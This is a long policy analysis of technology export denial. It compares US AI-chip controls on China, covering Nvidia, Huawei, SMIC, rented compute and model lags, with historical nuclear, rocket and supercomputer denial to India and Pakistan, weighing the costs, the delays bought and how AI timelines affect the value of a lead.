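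The big companies also began moving money to Chinese suppliers, much as Nvidia had predicted. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027 but was considering moving up to half of its Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers, including Enflame, a chipmaker it backs. Alibaba planned to spend more on its chip unit, T-Head, and ByteDance planned to spend more on chips it designs itself.

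These orders will buy much less computing power. At the prices in the Ascend section, a Huawei 950DT provides about a sixth as much 4-bit computing for the money as a B300. If Tencent moved half of a budget that would otherwise have bought B300s, the whole budget would buy about 40% less computing. This assumes Tencent can find the chips, but Reuters' sources said domestic production could not keep up with demand. Three of the sources expected total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow. Alibaba said it might lower its long-term target for data centres.

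The rule also weakens some of the Chinese chipmakers that gain customers from it. It limits their access to foreign foundries, and TSMC has suspended some of their advanced orders and steered the companies towards 28 and 40 nm processes. Huawei loses nothing from these limits, since TSMC stopped supplying it openly in 2020. Designers that can no longer use TSMC will have to compete with Huawei for SMIC's advanced wafers.

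Some companies had begun switching before November. In September, DeepSeek published its programming tools for Ascend and Alibaba announced a new AI chip. The Journal reports that DeepSeek has been training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei's chips. The companies could still rent Nvidia chips abroad at the time, and Washington was licensing the H200, so the November rule can't have caused these moves. Years of earlier restrictions and pressure from Beijing are likelier causes.

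### Which prediction fared better

The opponents of sales predicted 2026 more accurately than the supporters did. Beijing kept supporting domestic chips after Washington offered the H200, and Huawei still could not meet demand. Nothing suggests that the sales slowed Huawei. The opponents' claim that imports immediately add computing power was tested less, because so few H200s reached China, but the delay at Z.ai and the warning from Moonshot suggest that Chinese developers had gained a lot from the chips they rented.

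Chinese companies preferred Nvidia's chips, as Nvidia's side had argued. They trained on them for as long as they could and moved their budgets only when they expected to lose access. Rui Ma, founder of the research firm Tech Buzz China, told the Journal that tighter restrictions could eventually speed up Chinese chip development by making companies take it more seriously.

But the claim that sales would slow Huawei was never fairly tested, because Beijing kept most of the chips out. We can't tell from Huawei's progress in 2026 what would have happened if several hundred thousand H200s had gone straight into Chinese data centres.

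Beijing's refusal is some evidence for Nvidia's argument that its sales would hurt Huawei. Chinese laboratories were short of computing power, and DeepSeek was restricting the use of its chatbot to save capacity for training. If Beijing had thought imports would not harm Huawei, it would have had good reason to release 600,000 chips from Hong Kong. It may have held them back to protect Huawei, but it may also have feared hidden flaws or wanted something to bargain with.

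This is a serious problem for a policy of keeping China dependent, because Beijing can admit enough foreign chips to cover its worst shortages and reduce the number as Huawei's output grows. The seller would then lose the market after supplying computing power when China needed it most. The H20 went from legal to banned and back within about three months, which gave Beijing more reason to limit its reliance on American chips. Mike Kuiken, vice chair of a congressional commission on China, told the Journal that Chinese leaders believe they "cannot" depend on the technologies of democratic countries.

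Renting Nvidia chips to Chinese companies created more dependence than selling them did. Beijing's import restrictions did not stop these companies from using chips in Malaysia, and developers built their training schedules around those chips. Renting also gave Washington more leverage, because a data centre abroad can cut off Chinese customers if US policy changes, whereas an H200 already in Shanghai would keep working. But while it lasted, renting helped Chinese companies train the models that US controls were meant to slow.

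The argument for selling could strengthen if Huawei overcomes its memory shortage. Each Nvidia chip that entered China would then be more likely to displace a Huawei chip, as in the right-hand column of the example above. Beijing would also have more reason to keep Nvidia's chips out.

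## What denial costs the states that impose it

Nvidia was the first company to report a large loss after Washington restricted its H20 chip in April 2025. A state that refuses to sell a technology takes business from its own companies, and may also know less about what the target is doing. The target may retaliate, allies may object, and in nuclear power a refusal may make an accident more likely. The Office of Technology Assessment observed that most of the economic cost falls on the companies that make the controlled goods, while the benefit goes to national security as a whole. This gives companies a reason to exaggerate the cost and governments a reason to overlook it.

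### Lost chip sales

Nvidia (2025) took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold H20s and for supplies it had promised to buy. It had designed the H20 for China, so it could not easily sell the chips elsewhere. It was also unable to ship another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next. The charge and the lost sales overlap, because Nvidia would have used some of the unsold stock to fill the lost orders.

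Nvidia's managers put the Chinese market they had lost at $50 billion, according to *NVIDIA Posts Solid Results Despite China Ban* (Jander, 2025). That was the company's estimate of possible sales, and it wanted the restriction lifted. The *Segment Information* in Nvidia's annual accounts gives actual revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters. These figures include products other than AI chips and may include chips that Chinese companies used abroad.

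| Year ending in January | Customers based in China and Hong Kong ($ billion) | All customers ($ billion) | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 12.3 | 60.9 | 20% |
| 2025 | 25.0 | 130.5 | 19% |
| 2026 | 19.7 | 215.9 | 9% |

In the last of these years, revenue from Chinese customers fell by $5.4 billion and revenue from American customers rose by $72.1 billion. In February 2026 Nvidia left Chinese sales of data-centre processors out of its forecast. Its total revenue still doubled, reaching $115.8 billion in the quarter to October. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that the biggest cloud companies accounted for $60.1 billion of this. Smaller AI cloud companies and other businesses spent $47.5 billion, nearly three times as much as a year earlier. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reports a forecast of $130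 billion for the following quarter, again excluding China.

If Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, losing a Chinese order costs it only the difference between the Chinese price and the next buyer's. The loss would be much larger if the AI boom ended.

American toolmakers depend more on China. In October 2022 Lam Research forecast that the new equipment controls would reduce its 2023 sales by $2 billion to $2.5 billion. But Chinese factories then stockpiled the machines they could still buy, and China's share of Lam's revenue rose from 31% in the year to June 2022 to 42% two years later. This stockpiling postponed part of the loss and left Lam more exposed to any further restriction.

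### Lost reactor sales

The American share of reactor exports outside the communist countries fell from 86% in 1970–73 to 39% in 1978–80, according to *The rise of the autocratic nuclear marketplace*. This decline is weak evidence against the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, because Congress passed the Act only in 1978, three years after West Germany signed its large reactor agreement with Brazil.

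Other causes were already reducing the American share of reactor exports. The United States had sold all its uranium enrichment capacity, so it could not promise fuel to new foreign customers, and Congress blocked an expansion. Its home market was also collapsing. American companies planned 125 new nuclear plants in 1974, 64 in 1977 and 2 in 1984. This slump at home probably made American reactor builders less competitive abroad. A worldwide slump in orders would not by itself have reduced the American share, since every exporter would have suffered.

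The General Accounting Office, which audits the US government, could not determine the overall effect of the tighter export policies in 1980, but concluded that they were a significant reason for the loss of contracts in Brazil and Iran. Planned sales to Israel and Egypt also fell through.

The years after 1992 offer a rough test of how much the Act hurt American exporters. Once the other members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group also required full-scope safeguards, American companies were at much less of a disadvantage. But the United States exported only 6 power reactors between 1990 and 2020, while Russia exported 16. American companies probably lost several contracts because of the Act, but the decline of their industry at home did more lasting damage.

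### Market value and research money

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, examined the cost to US suppliers when Washington put one of their Chinese customers on an export control list. It covered 250 such listings between 2010 and 2022, affecting 156 suppliers. In the 20 trading days after a listing, the suppliers' shares fell 2.5% relative to what the wider market would have predicted.

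That is an average loss of $857 million per supplier, which the study multiplies by the number of suppliers to get a total of about $130 billion. An average loss of that size implies that the suppliers are worth roughly $34 billion on average, so a few very large ones probably account for much of the total.

The study also compared suppliers' accounts for three years before and after a listing with those of similar companies that exported to China but had no listed customers. The suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6% and employment by 6.6%, and banks became less willing to lend to them. The suppliers also dropped Chinese customers that were not on any list, perhaps because they feared these customers would resell the goods, and did not find replacements in the United States or allied countries. The main comparison leaves out the 17 cases, of 156, in which the customer's first listing was not the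 one that hurt the supplier's shares most. Leaving them out could exaggerate the losses, although the study reports similar but less precise results with those cases included.

Some of the loss reached ordinary investors. Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli found in *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk* that mutual funds holding the affected shares had lower returns and more volatility.

These results seem to conflict with Nvidia's experience, perhaps because the share price data end in 2022, before the AI boom, and because many suppliers' products have fewer alternative buyers than AI chips do.

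Chip companies argue that the greater danger is to research, because they use sales of current products to pay for developing the next generation. In 2020 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the US industry's trade group, publicised a Boston Consulting Group forecast that a complete ban on sales to China would cost US chip companies 37% of their revenue and force deep cuts in research. The United States never imposed a complete ban, so the forecast remains untested.

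The New York Fed study doesn't settle the question because it measures capital spending, which did not fall significantly, rather than research spending. Nvidia's accounts are evidence against the industry's argument. Its research spending in the quarter of the H20 charge was $4 billion, 47% higher than a year earlier. It returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the quarter to October 2026, so it had ample money for research. The argument is more plausible for smaller companies that lost Chinese customers and found no others.

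### Oversight and leverage

Selling a reactor gives the seller decades of access, because the plant needs fuel and maintenance for forty years or more and the seller can require inspections. Inspectors kept their access to the Canadian reactors in Rajasthan and Karachi after Canada withdrew, but the reactors that India and Pakistan built themselves came without such conditions. India still keeps eight power reactors outside safeguards, and Pakistan makes plutonium at Khushab, which is also closed to inspectors. Denial did not cause all of this, since India had decided to build two of the eight, at Madras, before the 1974 test.

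The United States tried to avoid losing its remaining influence at Tarapur. In 1980 President Carter narrowly persuaded Congress to allow more fuel to be supplied despite the 1978 Act. Senator Frank Church warned that India might otherwise turn to the Soviet Union. The Reagan administration later got around the American law by arranging for France to supply the fuel. By the end of Carter's term, his chief adviser on non-proliferation thought the United States had lost leverage because allies no longer considered it a reliable supplier.

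The US government may similarly have lost insight into China's chip industry. Since American engineers stopped working inside advanced Chinese factories in October 2022, outsiders have relied heavily on dismantled phones and anonymous sources. It is hard to say how much insight the government lost, because companies did not necessarily tell it what their engineers saw.

Nvidia no longer sells data-centre chips to China, so Washington has also lost the leverage it had from threatening to ban those sales. It still had some leverage through rented chips until it restricted them in November 2026.

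Refusing to sell can use up a supplier's leverage, but it can also create leverage. India agreed to put its civilian nuclear sites under inspection partly because it wanted suppliers to stop refusing to sell to it.

### Retaliation

India and Pakistan supplied little that the nuclear exporters needed, but China produces about 98% of the world's raw gallium and 60% of the world's germanium. Manufacturers use gallium in radar and power electronics, and germanium in optical fibre and infrared lenses. In July 2023, days after the Netherlands published its licensing rule for DUV machines, China announced that exporters of both metals would need licences. On December 3, 2024, the day after the United States announced controls on high-bandwidth memory, China banned sales of both metals to American buyers.

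The month before, the US Geological Survey had estimated that a complete ban on the two metals would reduce American GDP by about $3.4 billion. That is less than Nvidia's charge for the H20, though a shortage could matter more to the armed forces than its effect on GDP suggests.

China's controls on rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets, caused more visible disruption. This was not a cost of technology denial, because China imposed the controls in response to American tariffs. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven of the metals, and in May a magnet shortage forced Ford to close a Chicago car factory for a week.

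The events of that autumn are better evidence. In late September the United States extended the Entity List to many subsidiaries of listed firms. In October China announced much broader rare earth controls, which also covered some goods made abroad with Chinese materials. The two governments then suspended both measures for a year. China's controls on its own chokepoint had helped persuade the United States to suspend its rule.

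### Strain among allies

France resisted American nuclear policy in the 1970s for several reasons, which Stewart found in British files. French officials did not want a nuclear version of CoCom, the Cold War export control committee. They thought it discriminatory to tie exports to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which France had not signed, and worried that developing countries would think the nuclear suppliers were ganging up on them. West Germany insisted on selling sensitive technology to Brazil but wanted the suppliers to keep meeting.

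This disagreement made the controls less effective. Britain knew by 1976 that Pakistan might be looking for inverters, two years before it restricted them. The suppliers had no working arrangement for controlling goods with ordinary industrial uses, and a Department of Trade official worried about how a restriction would affect non-nuclear trade.

The Netherlands and Japan have cooperated more since 2022 than France did then, but often late, and the Dutch government has refused to ban servicing. Chinese officials reportedly warned Japan in 2024 that tighter controls would bring economic retaliation, which shows that American policy can impose economic costs on an ally.

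South Korea is exposed in another way, because Samsung and SK Hynix make a large share of their memory in China. In August 2025 the United States withdrew the companies' standing permission to bring American equipment into those factories, and later replaced it with annual approvals. In 2023, when China restricted purchases from the American memory maker Micron, the United States reportedly asked South Korea to discourage the two companies from taking Micron's customers.

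American companies have their own grievance, which is that foreign competitors gain from the listings. Crosignani and colleagues found that foreign suppliers of listed Chinese firms earned more after a listing, especially suppliers in countries allied with the United States. The United States is therefore asking allied governments to give up sales that its own policy helped their companies win.

### Withheld safety help

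Reactor operators learn about faults from the designer and from other plants, so cutting them off from that information can endanger people who had no part in the weapons programme. Pakistan ran the KANUPP reactor, on the edge of Karachi, for years without normal support from its Canadian designer.

Suppliers recognised that denial could make reactors less safe. Stewart notes that the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 1992 rule allowed exceptions on safety grounds. Russia used this exception to justify sending fuel to Tarapur in 2001, but most other members rejected the argument. A reactor that runs out of fuel can shut down, so a safety exception can become a way around the refusal to supply. Indian and Pakistani operators could also exchange safety information through the World Association of Nuclear Operators, set up after the Chernobyl accident.

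India's worst reactor accident is weak evidence that technology denial made its reactors less safe. In March 1993, broken turbine blades started a fire at the Narora plant, and one reactor lost all electrical power for about 17 hours. M. V. Ramana, a physicist critical of India's nuclear programme, has written that the turbine's foreign designer had warned of the fault in 1989 and that the Indian operator did not act. Isolation may have raised the risk of accidents at other plants, but nobody has measured by how much.

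### Which costs can be put in money

Write-downs, lost orders and falls in share prices can all be measured in money, but adding them together would count some losses twice. Share prices fall when investors expect lower profits, so the $130 billion fall in market value already includes the expected loss of future sales. The cost to the country is also smaller than the cost to the companies if other customers buy the goods or other employers hire the workers. Economists can also estimate the cost of a metal shortage, but not the value of a rule that a government suspends under pressure.

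There is no comparable way to put a monetary value on a reactor that inspectors cannot enter, or on an ally's reluctance to cooperate next time. In principle, the expected harm from withholding safety help is the damage an accident would do multiplied by the increase in its probability, but that increase is unknown. The Office of Technology Assessment considered requiring regular economic impact statements for export controls. Such statements would mostly record companies' losses, and could understate the harm of a policy that mainly sacrificed inspection or an ally's help.

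## How much time denial bought, compared across the cases

Estimates of delay in the seven main cases range from almost nothing to 17 years.

| Case | What suppliers refused | When a domestic version worked | Remaining foreign content | Delay (years) | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, power reactors | Canadian help, from 1974 | 1981 (Rajasthan 2) | About 10% of a new reactor by 2002 | About 5 for Rajasthan 2, uncertain for later reactors | Medium |
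| Pakistan, plutonium | French separation plant, 1978 | About 2000 | Belgian, French and Chinese technology, smuggled heavy-water plant | 10 to 17 | Low |
| Pakistan, enriched uranium | Centrifuge parts, from 1978 | 1983 to 1986 | European plans, imported parts and metals | 0 to 3 | Medium |
| India, rocket engine | Russian know-how, 1993 | 2014 | Russian design, some imported equipment and materials | 12 to 17 | Medium |
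| India, supercomputer | Cray X-MP/24, 1987 | 1991 | All the processors | 2 to 4 | Low |
| SMIC, advanced chips | EUV machines, 2019; other tools, 2020 to 2024 | 2021 (7 nm-class); 2028 forecast for the density of TSMC's N5 | Nearly all lithography machines | Under 2 to about 4, and growing for finer chips | Low |
| Huawei, AI chips | TSMC's manufacturing, 2020; high-bandwidth memory, 2024 | 2026 (Ascend 950) | Foreign memory in about a third of 2026 chips | 2 to 4 in performance per chip | Low |

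The confidence ratings are judgements, and they are higher where somebody had forecast a date before the refusal took effect or where a similar project gives a comparison. The supercomputer estimate depends on when India's laboratories would otherwise have had a machine they could use. Without the long negotiations, that might have been as early as 1987. Counting from 1989, when the smaller Cray started work under guard, gives the lower figure.

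The substitutes that came fastest usually relied most on foreign technology. India's PARAM supercomputer used foreign processors, Pakistan built its centrifuges from stolen plans, and Huawei kept selling AI chips after 2020 largely because it obtained TSMC dies and Korean memory. India made most of its reactors and its rocket engine at home, and both took longer.

The cases support only part of the Takshashila Institution's argument that, in the long term, most denial mainly speeds up rival industries. Every state in the table built some kind of substitute, but none clearly reached the capability sooner than it would have with open supply.

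### Why some delays were longer

Seven cases are too few to separate the causes, but having another technical route seems to have mattered most. When France cancelled the separation plant, Pakistan was already working on enrichment. C-DAC could replace one fast processor with many slow ones. ISRO had no such option, because only a cryogenic engine could lift the satellites it wanted to launch. SMIC could use multipatterning instead of EUV at 7 nm, but multipatterning becomes harder with every finer process.

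The number of suppliers mattered too. Few countries could sell a separation plant or a cryogenic engine, and in both cases the United States was able to pressure the country that had agreed to sell. Many companies sold the ordinary industrial parts for a centrifuge plant, so when one sale was blocked, Pakistan often turned to another seller.

An existing industry shortens the delay if it can make the missing item. Indian companies could learn to make the parts of a heavy-water reactor. China has much stronger industry than India or Pakistan had, but only one company in the world makes EUV machines, and being good at etching doesn't help much with making the mirrors in those machines.

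Willingness to bear the financial costs helps explain why Pakistan enriched uranium almost on schedule while India's power reactors fell decades behind their targets. Pakistan's leaders accepted the loss of American aid. In the 1990s, India's government gave its atomic energy department far less money than the department requested. The government had also refused to pay France's price for cryogenic technology. Buying from France might have spared ISRO the Russian deal, unless Washington had pressed France as well.

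How much time denial buys also depends on when it begins. The Takshashila Institution describes the barrier that the Nuclear Suppliers Group built around uranium enrichment after 1974 as nearly impenetrable. Pakistan got through it within about a decade because A. Q. Khan had taken the plans before most of the barrier existed.

### A fixed threshold and a moving frontier

The technologies that a nuclear weapons programme needs "have remained static", as Kemp wrote in a passage that Nextgov quotes. A state delayed by ten years can therefore still reach the same goal, and it needs only a small quantity of material to make a bomb.

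A small leak can therefore defeat this kind of denial. In 1982 a Japanese and a Norwegian company sold the Soviet Union nine precision milling machines for about $17 million. The Takshashila Institution recounts that these machines let the Soviets make much quieter submarine propellers, which cut American crews' detection range from about 100 miles to five. The US Defense Department estimated that compensating would cost $30 billion.

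Nine smuggled AI chips would make no difference, because AI developers need tens of thousands. Developers also compete with rivals whose chips keep improving, so a company that matches Nvidia's 2022 chip in 2026 has a chip two generations old. If the leader speeds up, a lag of the same number of years means a larger gap in performance. Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind Nvidia until at least 2030, but it expects the on-paper gap between the two companies' best chips to grow from about 7 times to 17.5 times in 2027.

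The quantities also make smuggling less useful. Epoch AI calculated that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory in 2028 as Chinese factories could supply, it would still produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia. The memory would cost more than $40 billion, which Epoch AI considers implausible.

Denial should therefore work better against AI chips than against bombs, but China's industry and market make it a much harder target than Pakistan was. In Kroenig's comparison of nuclear programmes, a country's own industry made more difference than foreign help. Unlike a plant that separates plutonium for weapons, a chip factory can also sell to makers of phones, cars and computers and spend the profits on better machines. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei makes the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s. That would be less than a fifth of Nvidia's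 likely output in 2028, but at least half of its output in 2026.

That quantity could matter even if Nvidia stays far ahead, because some uses of AI have fixed thresholds too. A model that can break into a hospital's network can still do so when better models exist, unless the hospital improves its defences. For uses like this, denial gains time in the same way it does with a bomb.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made the strongest claim that denial was failing when he said that China was "right behind us". In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman agree that Chinese hardware has been closing the gap on several measures, but point out that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still relied mainly on Nvidia's chips.

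### When domestic output replaces the lost imports

Denial cuts off imports at once, while any boost to domestic industry builds over years. The example below uses invented numbers to show how long the boost might take to make up for the loss.

Suppose a country imports 1 unit of computing power a year. In year 0 its own factories make 0.3 units, and their output is growing by 60% a year. From year 1, suppliers refuse to sell, and the new demand for domestic chips raises that growth to 100% a year.

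| Year | Supply without denial | Supply with denial | Difference that year | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.48 | 0.60 | −0.88 | −0.88 |
| 2 | 1.77 | 1.20 | −0.57 | −1.45 |
| 3 | 2.23 | 2.40 | +0.17 | −1.28 |
| 4 | 2.97 | 4.80 | +1.83 | +0.56 |

The country makes up its yearly loss in year 3 and its cumulative loss in year 4. If denial raises growth to only 70%, it does so in years 5 and 7 instead.

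The result also depends on what would have happened to imports without denial. If they would have doubled every year, from 1 unit in year 1 to 2 in year 2 and 4 in year 3, domestic output that also doubled every year would stay at 60% of the lost imports, and the country would never make up the loss.

This last version may be closest to the market for AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's output, measured in computing power, will roughly double each year between 2026 and 2028. If China had been free to buy a constant share of that output, its imports would have doubled each year too. But the conclusion that a country would never break even depends on its domestic output growing no faster than its imports would have. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output from Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone to grow about eightfold over the same two years, from a very small base. If growth like that continued,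 China would eventually break even.

Beijing might also have limited imports, as it did with the H200 in 2026. If so, China lost less to denial than its companies' demand for Nvidia's chips suggests.

Nobody has measured how much denial raises the growth of domestic output, which is the most important number in this calculation. Liu and colleagues studied research spending and patents, which measure effort rather than output. Critics of the chip controls generally assume a large effect on growth and supporters a small one, and in the example this difference can move the break-even date by several years.

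### Years behind in chips, months behind in models

Huawei's best AI chip is about four years behind Nvidia's, but the best Chinese AI models are only months behind American ones. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights so that anyone can download and run them. Researchers therefore often estimate China's lag by comparing these open models with the closed ones that American companies keep on their own computers.

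In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its measure was the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested two Chinese models on hacking tasks. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did as well on short tasks as models released four months before it, but on long simulated attacks it matched only a model released nearly seven months before it. The institute warns against applying these results to other abilities.

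Other tests found a longer lag. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. Developers can train their models on public questions, deliberately or not, so the longer estimate is probably closer to the truth. But testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose mistakes can make the models look worse than they are.

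Some analysts thought the US lead in AI had almost disappeared in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in tests of front-end coding. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute titled his report "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 significantly weaker at hacking than the newest leading models.

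The chip lag is much longer than the model lag partly because Chinese developers have mostly avoided Chinese chips. The Institute for Progress estimates that nearly a quarter of China's computing supply is rented abroad and another fifth comes from smuggled chips, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. Chinese companies also own many legally bought Nvidia chips.

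Foreign chips can't be the whole explanation, because the United States still has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. If computing power doubles every year, that gap amounts to four years of growth, yet 80,000 Hours puts Chinese models only six and a half months behind.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers three ways in which developers with little computing power might keep up:

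- They can invent more efficient methods. A shortage of chips encourages this, but testing new methods also takes a lot of computing, so richer companies have the advantage.
- They can copy other companies' methods. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several competitors followed within months, some using several times less computing.
- They can train on a stronger model's answers, a practice known as distillation. Epoch AI thinks this could save several times the computing, more than the other two, but probably not ten times.

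Distillation is also the most disputed of the three. Anthropic says it linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance and instead credits changes in the model's design.

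Chinese developers also learn from one another. aiproem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the "Months Behind" Myth in LLM Labs* reports that some people in the industry think DeepSeek publishes a strong base model and other companies refine it. If so, only one Chinese company has to pay for the most expensive stage of training.

In written testimony to a congressional committee, Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, said Chinese developers have less computing power because of a shortage of capital as well as export controls. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Some of the lag in Chinese models would therefore exist even if Nvidia could sell freely to China.

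By late 2026 American companies were blocking distillation more effectively and Washington had restricted rented chips. Chan told VOA (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026) that the distillation measures would hurt sooner because they affect the refinements between major models, while the limits on renting would affect the large training runs for flagship releases. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind.

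Chinese developers may still find ways to use less computing. In November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it says matches models three to four times its size. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs. If they can't, and the foreign chips run short, China's lag in models should start to move closer to its lag in chips.

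### What delay is worth under short and long timelines

A delay of a few years is worth most if something decisive happens during it. Its estimated value therefore depends on whether one expects AI to transform the economy and military power within a few years (short timelines) or over decades (long timelines). For the invented example above, the table gives the computing power the country has accumulated under denial as a percentage of what it would have had with open supply.

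| Assumption | By year 3 | By year 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Denial raises domestic growth from 60% to 100% | 77% | 368% |
| Denial raises domestic growth from 60% to 70% | 52% | 121% |
| Growth rises to 100%, but imports would have doubled yearly | 44% | 53% |

Denial has worked under all three assumptions if the decisive moment comes in year 3, but it has backfired under two of them, badly under the first, if that moment comes in year 8.

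If powerful AI is only a few years away, even a few months could matter. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China and so "every month counts". scaling01 argues in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that two or three more years of the present trend would produce AI able to do work that takes people months or years, giving whoever controlled it a huge strategic advantage. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, a country with a six-month lead has AI that can complete tasks 2.8 times as long as its rival's can, and a nine-month lead raises that to 4.8 times. Epoch AI says that leading companies may increasingly use AI to speed up their own research, which could widen their lead even if the gap in computing power stayed the same.

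The case for denial is weaker if AI timelines are long. Epoch AI thinks the gap between American and Chinese models is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years but is uncertain after that, and that China's chances of catching up in chips improve over time. If China made its own EUV machines and memory, it would also be permanently free of American leverage.

Delay sometimes gave leaders time to abandon a nuclear programme, but China is very unlikely to abandon AI, because it is commercially useful at every stage. Individual companies might have to, because DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai don't make a profit and need new models to attract investors. Ivan Su, an analyst at the financial firm Morningstar, told the Hindustan Times that for such companies "stalling out is an existential risk".

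Timelines also affect which controls are worth having. Limits on rented chips can delay a model within months, so they suit short timelines. Refusing to sell lithography machines works slowly, and most of its effect on SMIC is likely to come after 2028. Nvidia's case for selling chips depends on long timelines, because any harm to Huawei would come slowly.

The value of a lead also depends on how its holder uses it. UK AISI treats the lag in hacking ability as time for companies and governments to strengthen their defences with the best closed models before anyone can download an equally capable one. 80,000 Hours raises the possibility of using the lead to slow down and make AI safer. That would use up some of the time gained through denial, while Sacks and others who think every month matters want to keep all of it.
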